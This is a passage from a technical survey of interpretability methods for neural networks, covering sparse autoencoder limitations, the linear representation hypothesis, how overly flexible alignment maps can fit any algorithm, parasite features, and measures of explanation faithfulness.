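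(A plane has as many points as three-dimensional space, so some reversible map between them exists, and the definition does not require the map to be continuous. But no such map can match the way the layer adds up its feature directions, because that sum sends many different settings to the same point.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates a trained network's feature directions from a large sample of that network's activations. Its middle layer is much wider than the layer under study. Researchers call the units in this middle layer latents, which distinguishes them from the features they are supposed to match.

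Templeton and colleagues used a standard design. The encoder computes the value zᵢ of each latent from the activations:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and tries to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum, where c is a constant vector:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The collection of decoder directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average of

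|h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁|d₁| + z₂|d₂| + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. With more latents than dimensions, there are usually many ways to rebuild the same activations, and the penalty favours those that use few latents. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

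The two parts of the loss conflict even in the simplest case. Suppose a feature has strength s, and a latent with activation z has a direction of length 1 that matches the feature's. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder reconstructs a feature of strength 1 at only 0.9, and z is zero for any feature weaker than 0.1. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero, so they can control sparsity without a penalty on size.

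### Is a dictionary a reversible translation?

Geiger and colleagues include sparse autoencoders in their framework if they reconstruct the network's activations perfectly. The encoder would then be a bijective translation and the decoder its inverse. They add that the reconstruction error is never zero in practice, so real sparse autoencoders are approximate transformations of the network.

If there are more latents than dimensions, perfect reconstruction is not enough for an experimenter who sets a latent. It guarantees that encoding activations and then decoding them returns the same activations. The experimenter also needs a guarantee that decoding a list of latents and then encoding the result returns the same latents.

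A dictionary of two latents for a single neuron with activation h, again an original example, shows the difference. Let z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h), and let the decoder compute z₁ − z₂. This rebuilds every activation exactly, but the encoder never makes both latents positive. If h is −2, then z₁ is 0 and z₂ is 2. If we now set z₁ to 3, the decoder outputs an activation of 1, which the encoder maps to z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. After re-encoding, z₁ is no longer the 3 we set, and z₂ has also changed.

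Both laws fail here. If we now set the first latent back to 0, the activation becomes 0, whereas setting it to 0 at the start would have left the activation at −2. So the later setting does not cancel the earlier one. The order of the settings also matters. Starting from −2, setting the first latent to 3 and then the second to 0 gives an activation of 1, but the reverse order gives 3.

Larger dictionaries have the same problem. However many latents there are, the activations of m neurons can only produce combinations of latent values that lie on an m-dimensional surface. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million latents, so almost every combination lies off this surface, and an experimenter who sets one latent will typically create a combination that the neurons can't produce.

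An experimenter can avoid the inconsistency by encoding once, changing all the chosen latents together and then decoding, so that the result cannot depend on order. But the network receives only the decoded activations. In the example, latents of 3 and 2 produce the same activation as latents of 1 and 0, so the network cannot treat them differently. Being able to set the autoencoder's latents separately therefore doesn't show that they are variables of the network.

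Another fix is to allow only interventions that keep the latents within combinations the encoder can produce. This makes the translation reversible, but whether an experimenter may set one latent then depends on the values of the others. Features in superposition could be modular in this weaker sense, but only for sparse combinations.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Real dictionaries have large reconstruction errors. Templeton and colleagues report that their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, each explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may have been unexplained. Adding latents also brought diminishing returns, since the share of latents that were never active rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

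Shi and colleagues collect similar measurements, mostly on models released in 2024 or earlier. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the trend continued, even an enormous dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they measured, and it may reflect the limits of this method rather than a limit on all methods.

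A direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect on a model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues (2024) found a direction with very high variance that had almost no effect on the output except at the first token. An ordinary dictionary, trained to preserve the model's activations, used 593 latents for this direction, while one they trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Conversely, a small part of the activations can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive and one containing the rest. The sensitive part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's sensitive part placed the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Their experiments used proprietary models,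 and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. Still, an autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance could in principle miss the 10% that controls the answer.

Researchers can check this by running the network on the rebuilt activations or by measuring how much of a computation passes through the reconstruction errors. Marks and colleagues (2025) used latents to explain how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But their method kept the reconstruction errors as unexplained parts of the circuit, and removing those in the network's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model.

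Ameisen and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the outputs of later sublayers. In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by the strength of each path, ran through error terms, which supply whatever the latents miss. The complete graph reproduced the model exactly on a given prompt only because it included these terms.

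No setting improves every measure. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 dictionaries across seven designs. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made the latents easier to describe in every design. In all but one, it also worsened absorption, a fault in which a latent fails to respond to some inputs that contain its concept. The exception, a Matryoshka dictionary, is trained as nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activations alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar tradeoff in the number of active latents. Latents merged features that tend to occur together when too few were active, and mixed features in another way when too many were.

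### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. This can be a genuine refinement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) saw a latent for apostrophes split into latents for apostrophes in particular contexts.

Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed that splitting can also occur when a feature has no finer structure. They generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, so there were only two features to find. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. Since the training objective can favor extra latents in this way, a split latent may not correspond to a division inside the network. They also found a simple yes-or-no property in GPT-2 small spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with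 no apparent theme.

The penalty also causes absorption. Suppose a layer has one direction for "starts with S" and another, perpendicular to it, for the word "short". The natural dictionary has one latent for each. On the word "short", both latents have the value 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Suppose instead that the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", and the "short" latent's direction is the sum of the two original directions. The dictionary still reconstructs every activation exactly. On "short", only one latent is active, and its direction has length √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

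Chanin and colleagues (2025) derived this effect for any feature that occurs only when a more general one does. Their derivation doesn't require superposition, since the two features' directions are perpendicular. The resulting latent looks like a clean detector because its top examples all begin with S, but it has exceptions that those examples don't reveal. Setting the latent to zero to remove the letter S would have no effect on "short", where it is already zero.

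They found such a case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S quite well but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word did. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6. Setting any other latent to zero changed the score by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35. Shi and colleagues caution that this rate depends on thresholds chosen by hand and that the tests covered only first letters.

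A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can fail in another way, because the autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together. So simply making the dictionary smaller doesn't avoid these faults.

### Canonical units

If a network has a definite list of features, dictionaries of different sizes should find parts of the same list. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this. They called units canonical if they were unique, complete and atomic, meaning roughly that there is one right list, nothing is missing from it and no unit on it breaks down further.

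To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Latents whose directions had no close match in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10%.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta" autoencoder had only 2,304 latents, yet it explained 55% of the variance of those directions with about four active latents for each. The paper concludes that many latents are compositions and that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units. For example, a latent for a German physicist might combine directions for Germany and for science.

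That conclusion is a sound warning about dictionaries, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the network. Almost half the variance of the decoder directions remained unexplained, and the test included no interventions on the model to check whether it uses the supposed components separately. Shi and colleagues also note that the sparsity penalty encourages compositions, because using one latent for a combination can incur a smaller penalty than using one for each part. The network might have canonical features that this method does not isolate, or it might have none.

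Retraining from different random starting weights, or seeds, tests whether the list is unique. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries with 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is much better than chance, since random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. It is still a loose match, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees.

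Agreement between runs also depends on the method. Braun and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output learned different features with different seeds, while those trained on activations were stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that one newer design appeared stable because all its runs began from the same weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) studied which latents fail to return from run to run. The stable ones carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to superficial patterns in the text, but they clustered in subspaces that did return. The researchers suggest that each run produces different axes for the same subspace. If so, a subspace might be a better unit than a latent.

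Some researchers look for stable units in the weights instead. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model into simple components. When they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active latents in comparable transcoders grew with dictionary size. This stability is encouraging, but they could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

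### Scores that random dictionaries can reach

An autoencoder's latents may look convincing even if training contributes little to them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by freezing either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values and training the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or above.

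Shi and colleagues summarise the main scores. The causal editing test comes from *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing the others.

| Test | Trained dictionaries | Frozen or constrained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing on *RAVEL* | 0.72 | 0.73 |

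When the test allowed five latents for each concept, the trained dictionaries' lead was still only about 3 to 8%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also replaced the network's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much worse the network predicted text. The frozen versions did modestly worse than fully trained dictionaries, but the milder version closely matched the trained ReLU dictionaries and sometimes beat them.

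These results greatly weaken the argument that a dictionary must have found the network's features because its latents are easy to describe. They don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because every control still learned something. With a frozen decoder, for example, the encoder could still learn when each latent should be active, which is what detection tests measure. In the milder version, the directions are only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can align that component with a real feature.

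The causal result in particular rests on a single informative layer. Shi and colleagues note that at the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama, trained and control dictionaries both scored close to 0.5 on *RAVEL*. Makelov and colleagues had earlier tried a randomly frozen decoder on a different causal task. They edited a few latents in GPT-2 small to imitate the effect of changing the names in a sentence, and the frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

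Artificial data allow a more direct test because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, the share recovered rose to 7–9%, almost all of it from the most common features. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. But the outcome depends heavily on the design, since a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in one of these experiments.

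Some of the tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026) built an ideal dictionary for artificial data by giving it a quarter of the true directions and their exact values. On one *SAEBench* measure, which checks whether removing latents removes an unwanted correlation, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the ideal one. A dictionary may therefore be better or worse than its score on such a measure suggests.

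### What dictionaries are still good for

A dictionary can be useful even if its units aren't canonical. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. These latents are therefore unlikely to be tracking only particular wording. Changing the values of selected latents also changed the model's output in ways that fitted the latents' descriptions.

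Successful steering of this kind shows that a direction affects behaviour, which top examples can't show. It doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction that way. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can push activations to values that no input would produce. Steering may reveal how to control a network without revealing how the network reasons. Templeton and colleagues also selected their examples from successful cases and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand.

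Board games offer a fairer test of detection because the rules determine exactly what there is to find. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. They reconstructed the board from latents that had proved precise in training, with a score of 0.85. Dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised transformer scored 0.01, so the information came from what the chess model had learned. Linear probes scored 0.98, but each needed labelled examples of its target property.

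Supervised methods have the same advantage in language models. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting 500 named concepts in Gemma 2. Simple methods, such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept, beat sparse autoencoders. Prompting the model scored highest for steering. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried conditions that might favour dictionaries, including scarce data and wrong labels. Dictionaries won on some datasets, but ordinary logistic regression was better on average in every condition.

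The case for dictionaries is therefore strongest when nobody has named the concept beforehand. Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, whereas a dictionary gives them candidates to test by intervention. Shi and colleagues observe that comparisons on named concepts do not measure this benefit.

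## How freely the features may be chosen

A modular feature can come from any reversible change of variables, but most researchers search only among rotations. This search misses features that a network stores in a curved or layered form, but if we allow every reversible change of variables, we can make almost any explanation fit almost any network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a small circuit to show how much a more general map can change. The circuit solves the equality task and stores two intermediate values. The first is whether the first pair matches, and the second is the final answer, which the circuit copies to its output. They replace the second value with a new variable that is true if the answer agrees with the first value. The answer is "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so the new variable is whether the second pair matches. The translated circuit stores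 whether each pair matches and compares the two values in its last step.

The translation is reversible, so both descriptions are complete, but the circuit has already compared the pairs in only one of them. No rotation converts one description into the other. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the relation of the second pair is the first value multiplied by the answer, and a rotation cannot multiply two coordinates.

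### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for rotations is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features correspond to directions or linear subspaces of activation space. Park and colleagues (2023) distinguished three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that the difference between the activations for "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The second is that a linear probe can read the feature. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the feature in the model's output.

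The hypothesis also has a weak form, that networks represent many features linearly, and a strong form, that they represent all features linearly. The weak form has a lot of support, but only the strong form could guarantee that a search over rotations will find the feature we are looking for.

Even the strong form isn't quite enough, because no rotation can separate features in superposition, even if each has its own direction.

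It also matters whether "linear" means one direction per feature or allows a subspace with several dimensions. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Olah and Jermyn argued in 2024 that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, because linearity is about whether features add and scale in the right way.

### Circles, spirals and onions

Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), no single direction captures the day, but the plane that contains the circle does. An experimenter can therefore isolate this plane with an ordinary rotation and swap one day for another.

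The circle still matters for anyone who steers a model by adding vectors. Moving from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday. To move every day forward by one, we have to rotate the plane by about 51 degrees.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles a line while moving along it. A helix fits in a linear subspace with a few dimensions, so this finding counts against the view that each feature is a single direction but doesn't rule out the view that each feature has its own subspace.

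In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a harder case, "onion" representations. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution. Suppose the first token is written at full strength, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth, all along the same set of directions. The sequence "cat, dog" becomes the cat direction plus 0.1 times the dog direction. To read the second token, a decoder must identify the largest contribution, subtract it and magnify what is left. The second token has no subspace of its own, because every position uses the same directions.

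| Finding | One direction per feature | One linear subspace per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week on a circle | No | Yes, a plane |
| Numbers on a helix | No | Yes, with a few dimensions |
| Tokens stored by magnitude | No | No |

If "linear" includes subspaces, only the last result contradicts the strong form. It is unclear how widely this result applies, because Csordás and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks did have linear representations. There is also some evidence against the strong form from language models. White and colleagues (2021) recovered the syntactic structure of sentences better with a nonlinear probe than with a linear probe with the same number of parameters. However, a probe cannot show that the model uses the information in that form.

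With the linear hypothesis in doubt, Geiger and colleagues leave the kind of map to be settled by experiment. They are optimistic about such experiments because researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. But an experiment can settle the question only if some possible results would count against the proposed features, and there may be no such results if the map is unrestricted.

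### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, a reversible map in each layer makes the network pass every interchange intervention:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
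4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer on every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper also proves that transformers with random starting weights almost always meet the second one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models whose final layer is so narrow that some words in the vocabulary can never be the top prediction, but such words seem to be rare.

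The proof is easiest to follow on the equality task, which has 16 inputs. We use a layer of two neurons and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, Y1, which is the relation of the first pair. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and have the map send the activations of input n to the coordinates (n, n), which is possible because all 16 inputs have different activations. We assign the first coordinate to Y1 and leave the second unassigned. The first coordinate identifies the input, so it also determines the value of Y1.

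Now copy the first coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 3. The result is (7, 3), a pair that no ordinary run produces, so we are free to decide which activations it should stand for. We look up what the algorithm outputs on input 3 when Y1 comes from input 7. Then we choose any unused activations that make the network give that output, and let (7, 3) translate back to those. We do the same for all 240 pairs of different inputs. (In the other 16 pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. That is why the network has to be right already.)

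The network passes all 256 tests, but only because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the map. The later layers only have to produce "true" for some activations and "false" for others. The same construction works with infinitely many inputs, because a layer of real-valued neurons has far more possible activations than there are inputs.

The formal definition allows this map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a reversible translation can be combined with a further abstraction, so an algorithm that fits the translated network also fits the original.

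Philosophers met a similar problem long before. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states and transitions to those of the computation. Many philosophers then concluded from "triviality arguments" that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring that the causal relations among the system's parts match the computation as well. The theorem shows that even a match under intervention is too easy to find if we may choose the parts freely.

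### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

A map that exists in theory could be impossible to learn in practice, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also tried to train such maps by repeating distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. Each layer of the network adds a learned function of some coordinates to the others. Subtracting the same function undoes this step, so the whole map is reversible however complicated the functions are.

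With rotations, the two pair relations in the equality task had appeared in the first layer, and almost nothing had appeared in the third. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated which layer held the variables. A complex enough map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

The learned maps were still far weaker than the one in the proof. The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the trained network stores that identity but that the map was too small to use it.

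A second task gives a clearer test, because the experimenters knew what the network had learned. Let A, B and C say whether each of three pairs of vectors match. The network has to compute

(A and B) or (B and C)

which always has the same value as

B and (A or C)

The first formula corresponds to an algorithm with the variables "A and B" and "B and C", and the second to one with the variables "B" and "A or C". The experimenters trained a network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and tested both algorithms there. With rotations, the first algorithm scored perfectly and the second only about 0.75. In a network trained to use the second algorithm instead, the second scored perfectly and the first about 0.65. With the nonlinear map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

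The nonlinear map must have used information that the first algorithm doesn't need. Both variables of the first algorithm are false when only A is true and also when nothing is true. But if we then make B true, the second algorithm outputs "true" for the first input and "false" for the second. A layer that stored only the first algorithm's variables could not distinguish these inputs. So the layer must have kept some extra information about A, which the map turned into the required output.

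In the indirect object identification task, a language model reads a text such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The experimenters tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose with the model's performance.

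### What new inputs can reveal

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so an obvious remedy is to test it on new inputs. In the first language model experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the experimenters used different names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the random model, so the earlier map for that model had evidently learned something about particular names. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored fairly high.

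This is the best answer to the dilemma so far, but it depends on what is new about the test. In the equality task and the one with A, B and C, the test inputs were also new, because the experimenters generated them at random. The nonlinear maps still passed, even for an algorithm that the network had not been trained to use, so new examples from the same source are too weak a test. New names made a difference because memorising the old names did not help a map with the new ones.

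Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that which mappings to accept is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. On this view, a mapping is justified by predicting what the network does in situations that weren't used to construct it. A table of stored answers cannot do this, even if it describes past experiments perfectly.

Another approach is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers debated the same limit for probes, since a powerful probe can learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the network. They proposed comparing each probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe. Arora and colleagues (2024) applied the comparison with arbitrary labels to causal methods. But researchers never agreed on a standard for probes, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers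 no principled way to choose a standard for alignment maps either.

Its results suggest measuring the complexity of the simplest map that works, which may be more informative than the best score any map can reach. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, until maps with only one or two layers fitted perfectly. A researcher would still have to choose a measure of complexity, and a change of variables that is simple under one measure can be complicated under another.

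### When linear maps mislead

Restricting the map to rotations blocks the construction in the proof, but a successful swap can still be misleading. Makelov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an "interpretability illusion" in which changing a subspace produces the expected behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

A network with one input, x, and three hidden neurons is enough to produce it:

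| Neuron | Normal activation | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

The output is 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3, which equals x. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from neuron 3. Neuron 1 carries the input but affects nothing.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying either neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone from the source doesn't change the output. But copying the value along the direction halfway between their axes, (0.71, 0.71, 0), adds 2 to both neurons, so the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works for every base and source, so this direction has perfect interchange intervention accuracy even though it doesn't involve neuron 3.

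Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such cases may be artefacts of how one evaluates the intervention, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. According to *Parasite Features*, they argue that there is nothing inherently wrong if an intervention changes parts of the activations that do not affect the output.

A direction can be the correct one for a feature even if part of it has no effect. Suppose a layer writes a feature along (0.94, 0.34) and the next layer reads only the first neuron. Copying the feature from another run changes both neurons, but the change in the second has no effect. The direction is still correct because the network writes the feature along it, so a rule that rejected every direction with an ineffective part would wrongly reject this one.

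The swap in the three-neuron network seems wrong because it activates a neuron that is otherwise always zero. An experimenter could detect this by checking whether the activations after the swap resemble those of ordinary runs. This check is useful but would not catch every spurious feature.

*Parasite Features* describes a case that it would miss. A language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The model is then given an extra neuron that records the subject's grammatical gender but has no outgoing weights. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, so gender cannot influence the verb. But a linear map can make gender appear to influence it.

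Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let n be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The following map is linear and reversible:

first coordinate = g

second coordinate = n − g

"The man next to the counter" has g = −1 and n = −1, so its coordinates are (−1, 0). If we copy the first coordinate from "the woman next to the counter", we get (1, 0). This translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, and the model continues with "are". Gender now appears to control the verb. The activations after the swap are those of "the women next to the counter", so they are ordinary.

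In this example, running the model without any intervention exposes the error. If gender controlled the verb, the model would output "are" after "the woman", but it outputs "is". Swapping the gender between two sentences about a woman also leaves the verb singular. A test that includes only swaps between a man and a woman would miss the error.

This trick is more limited with a rotation. With these numbers, a rotation can move n at most half as far as g changes, from −1 to 0, which leaves "is" and "are" tied. But if the gender neuron ranged from −2 to 2, the same rotation would move n all the way to 1. *Parasite Features* calls such combinations parasite features, and reports that distributed alignment search finds them in subject–verb agreement and in two-digit addition. Those experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

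Limiting how far a map may stretch the activations would rule out some choices of features. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* requires that the linear maps in its definition of a representation, in either direction, never lengthen a vector. The gender map breaks this rule because changing its first coordinate by 1 moves the activations by 1.41. The rule would still allow the rotation with the wider gender neuron.

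### Several explanations of one network

Even a legitimate map can allow more than one explanation. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then used rotations to test several accounts of what the network had computed up to each layer.

In the first four layers, each of the three numbers could be swapped separately with high accuracy, which suggests that the model had not yet added any of them. But an algorithm whose only variable is the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer. Taken literally, this would mean that the model had already computed the sum in the first four layers, which contradicts the first result.

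The complete-sum algorithm's perfect score is less informative than it looks. The algorithm predicts only that the output will change to match the sum copied from another run. Copying all three numbers also copies their sum, so any subspace that carries everything relevant to the answer will pass. Pîslar and colleagues therefore treat this algorithm as trivial. Their more informative result is that no other algorithm was fully accurate between the early and late layers. The one that adds the first two numbers before the third did better than those that begin with another pair.

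Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in small networks that compute logical functions, where they could check all the candidate explanations. They found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with different subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* also notes that a given algorithm can align with a given network in more than one way.

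Two explanations can both be right if one leaves out a variable that the other includes, as with two of the equality algorithms, or if the network stores a variable twice and they locate it in different subspaces. But it is a problem when they disagree about something we care about, such as whether the model has already reached its answer in a given layer. Anyone who wanted to intervene before that point would need to know which explanation to believe. Perfect scores for both cannot settle this, but an experiment on which they make different predictions might.

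### What a restriction has to achieve

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case. A researcher with good reason to think a feature is linear can restrict the map to linear functions, and anyone else has to weigh accuracy against complexity. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open what makes a restriction good.

The map should be able to describe how the network stores a feature without being able to compute the feature's effects itself. Rotations are too restrictive for the onion representations, and the map in the proof is far too flexible. The right limit may differ between networks, so researchers need to check it. They can apply the same kind of map to a network with random weights and to algorithms they know the original network does not use. If these score as well as the proposed explanation, the map is too flexible for the score to support that explanation.

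That check mainly guards against flexible maps. Simple maps can also produce parasite features, so restricting the map's form will not remove them all. The link between what a feature responds to and what it changes has to exist in the network when nobody intervenes. In the language model with the extra neuron, the subject's gender and the verb were both real variables, but only the map connected them.

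When the researcher chooses the restriction also matters. Someone who tries rotations first, then general linear maps and then larger and larger nonlinear ones will eventually find a map that fits, and the final score will not show how many maps were tried. If the researcher fixes the kind of map in advance and tests it on a new kind of input, a high score is much harder to get by accident.

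## Measuring partial faithfulness

Even with a well-chosen map, a short algorithm rarely matches a large network perfectly, so researchers need to say how close the match is and in what respect.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that faithfulness should come in degrees. They distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A program trained on explanations written by people can produce convincing reasons for another model's decisions, even if those aren't the model's real reasons. If a judge mistakes such an explanation for the actual reasoning behind a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

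An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose using human ratings to test faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

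Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and refute methods with counterexamples, as researchers mostly did at the time. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. They suggested grading a method's faithfulness across models and tasks, or across regions of the input space, because it might be faithful enough for some but not others. They left the formal definition as a challenge to the field.

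### The all-or-nothing standard

A graded measure still needs a definition of a perfect match. Geiger and colleagues use the notion of an exact transformation, which they adapt from work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017. It requires two translations. The first, τ, converts a complete list of the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. Unlike a bijective translation, it may discard detail. The second, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

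τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I)

The equation requires that intervening and then translating give the same result as translating and then intervening. It must hold for every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones, so a single exception makes it fail.

The translation ω doesn't have to cover every intervention. In the hand-written equality network, neurons 1 and 2 together stand for the relation of the first pair, so an intervention on neuron 1 alone may have no counterpart in the algorithm. But if ω covers too few interventions, the standard can be too easy to meet. If ω covered only changes to the input, the algorithm would have to match the network only in ordinary runs. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) therefore also defines a strong form of abstraction, in which every possible intervention on the algorithm's variables must be the translation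 of some intervention on the network.

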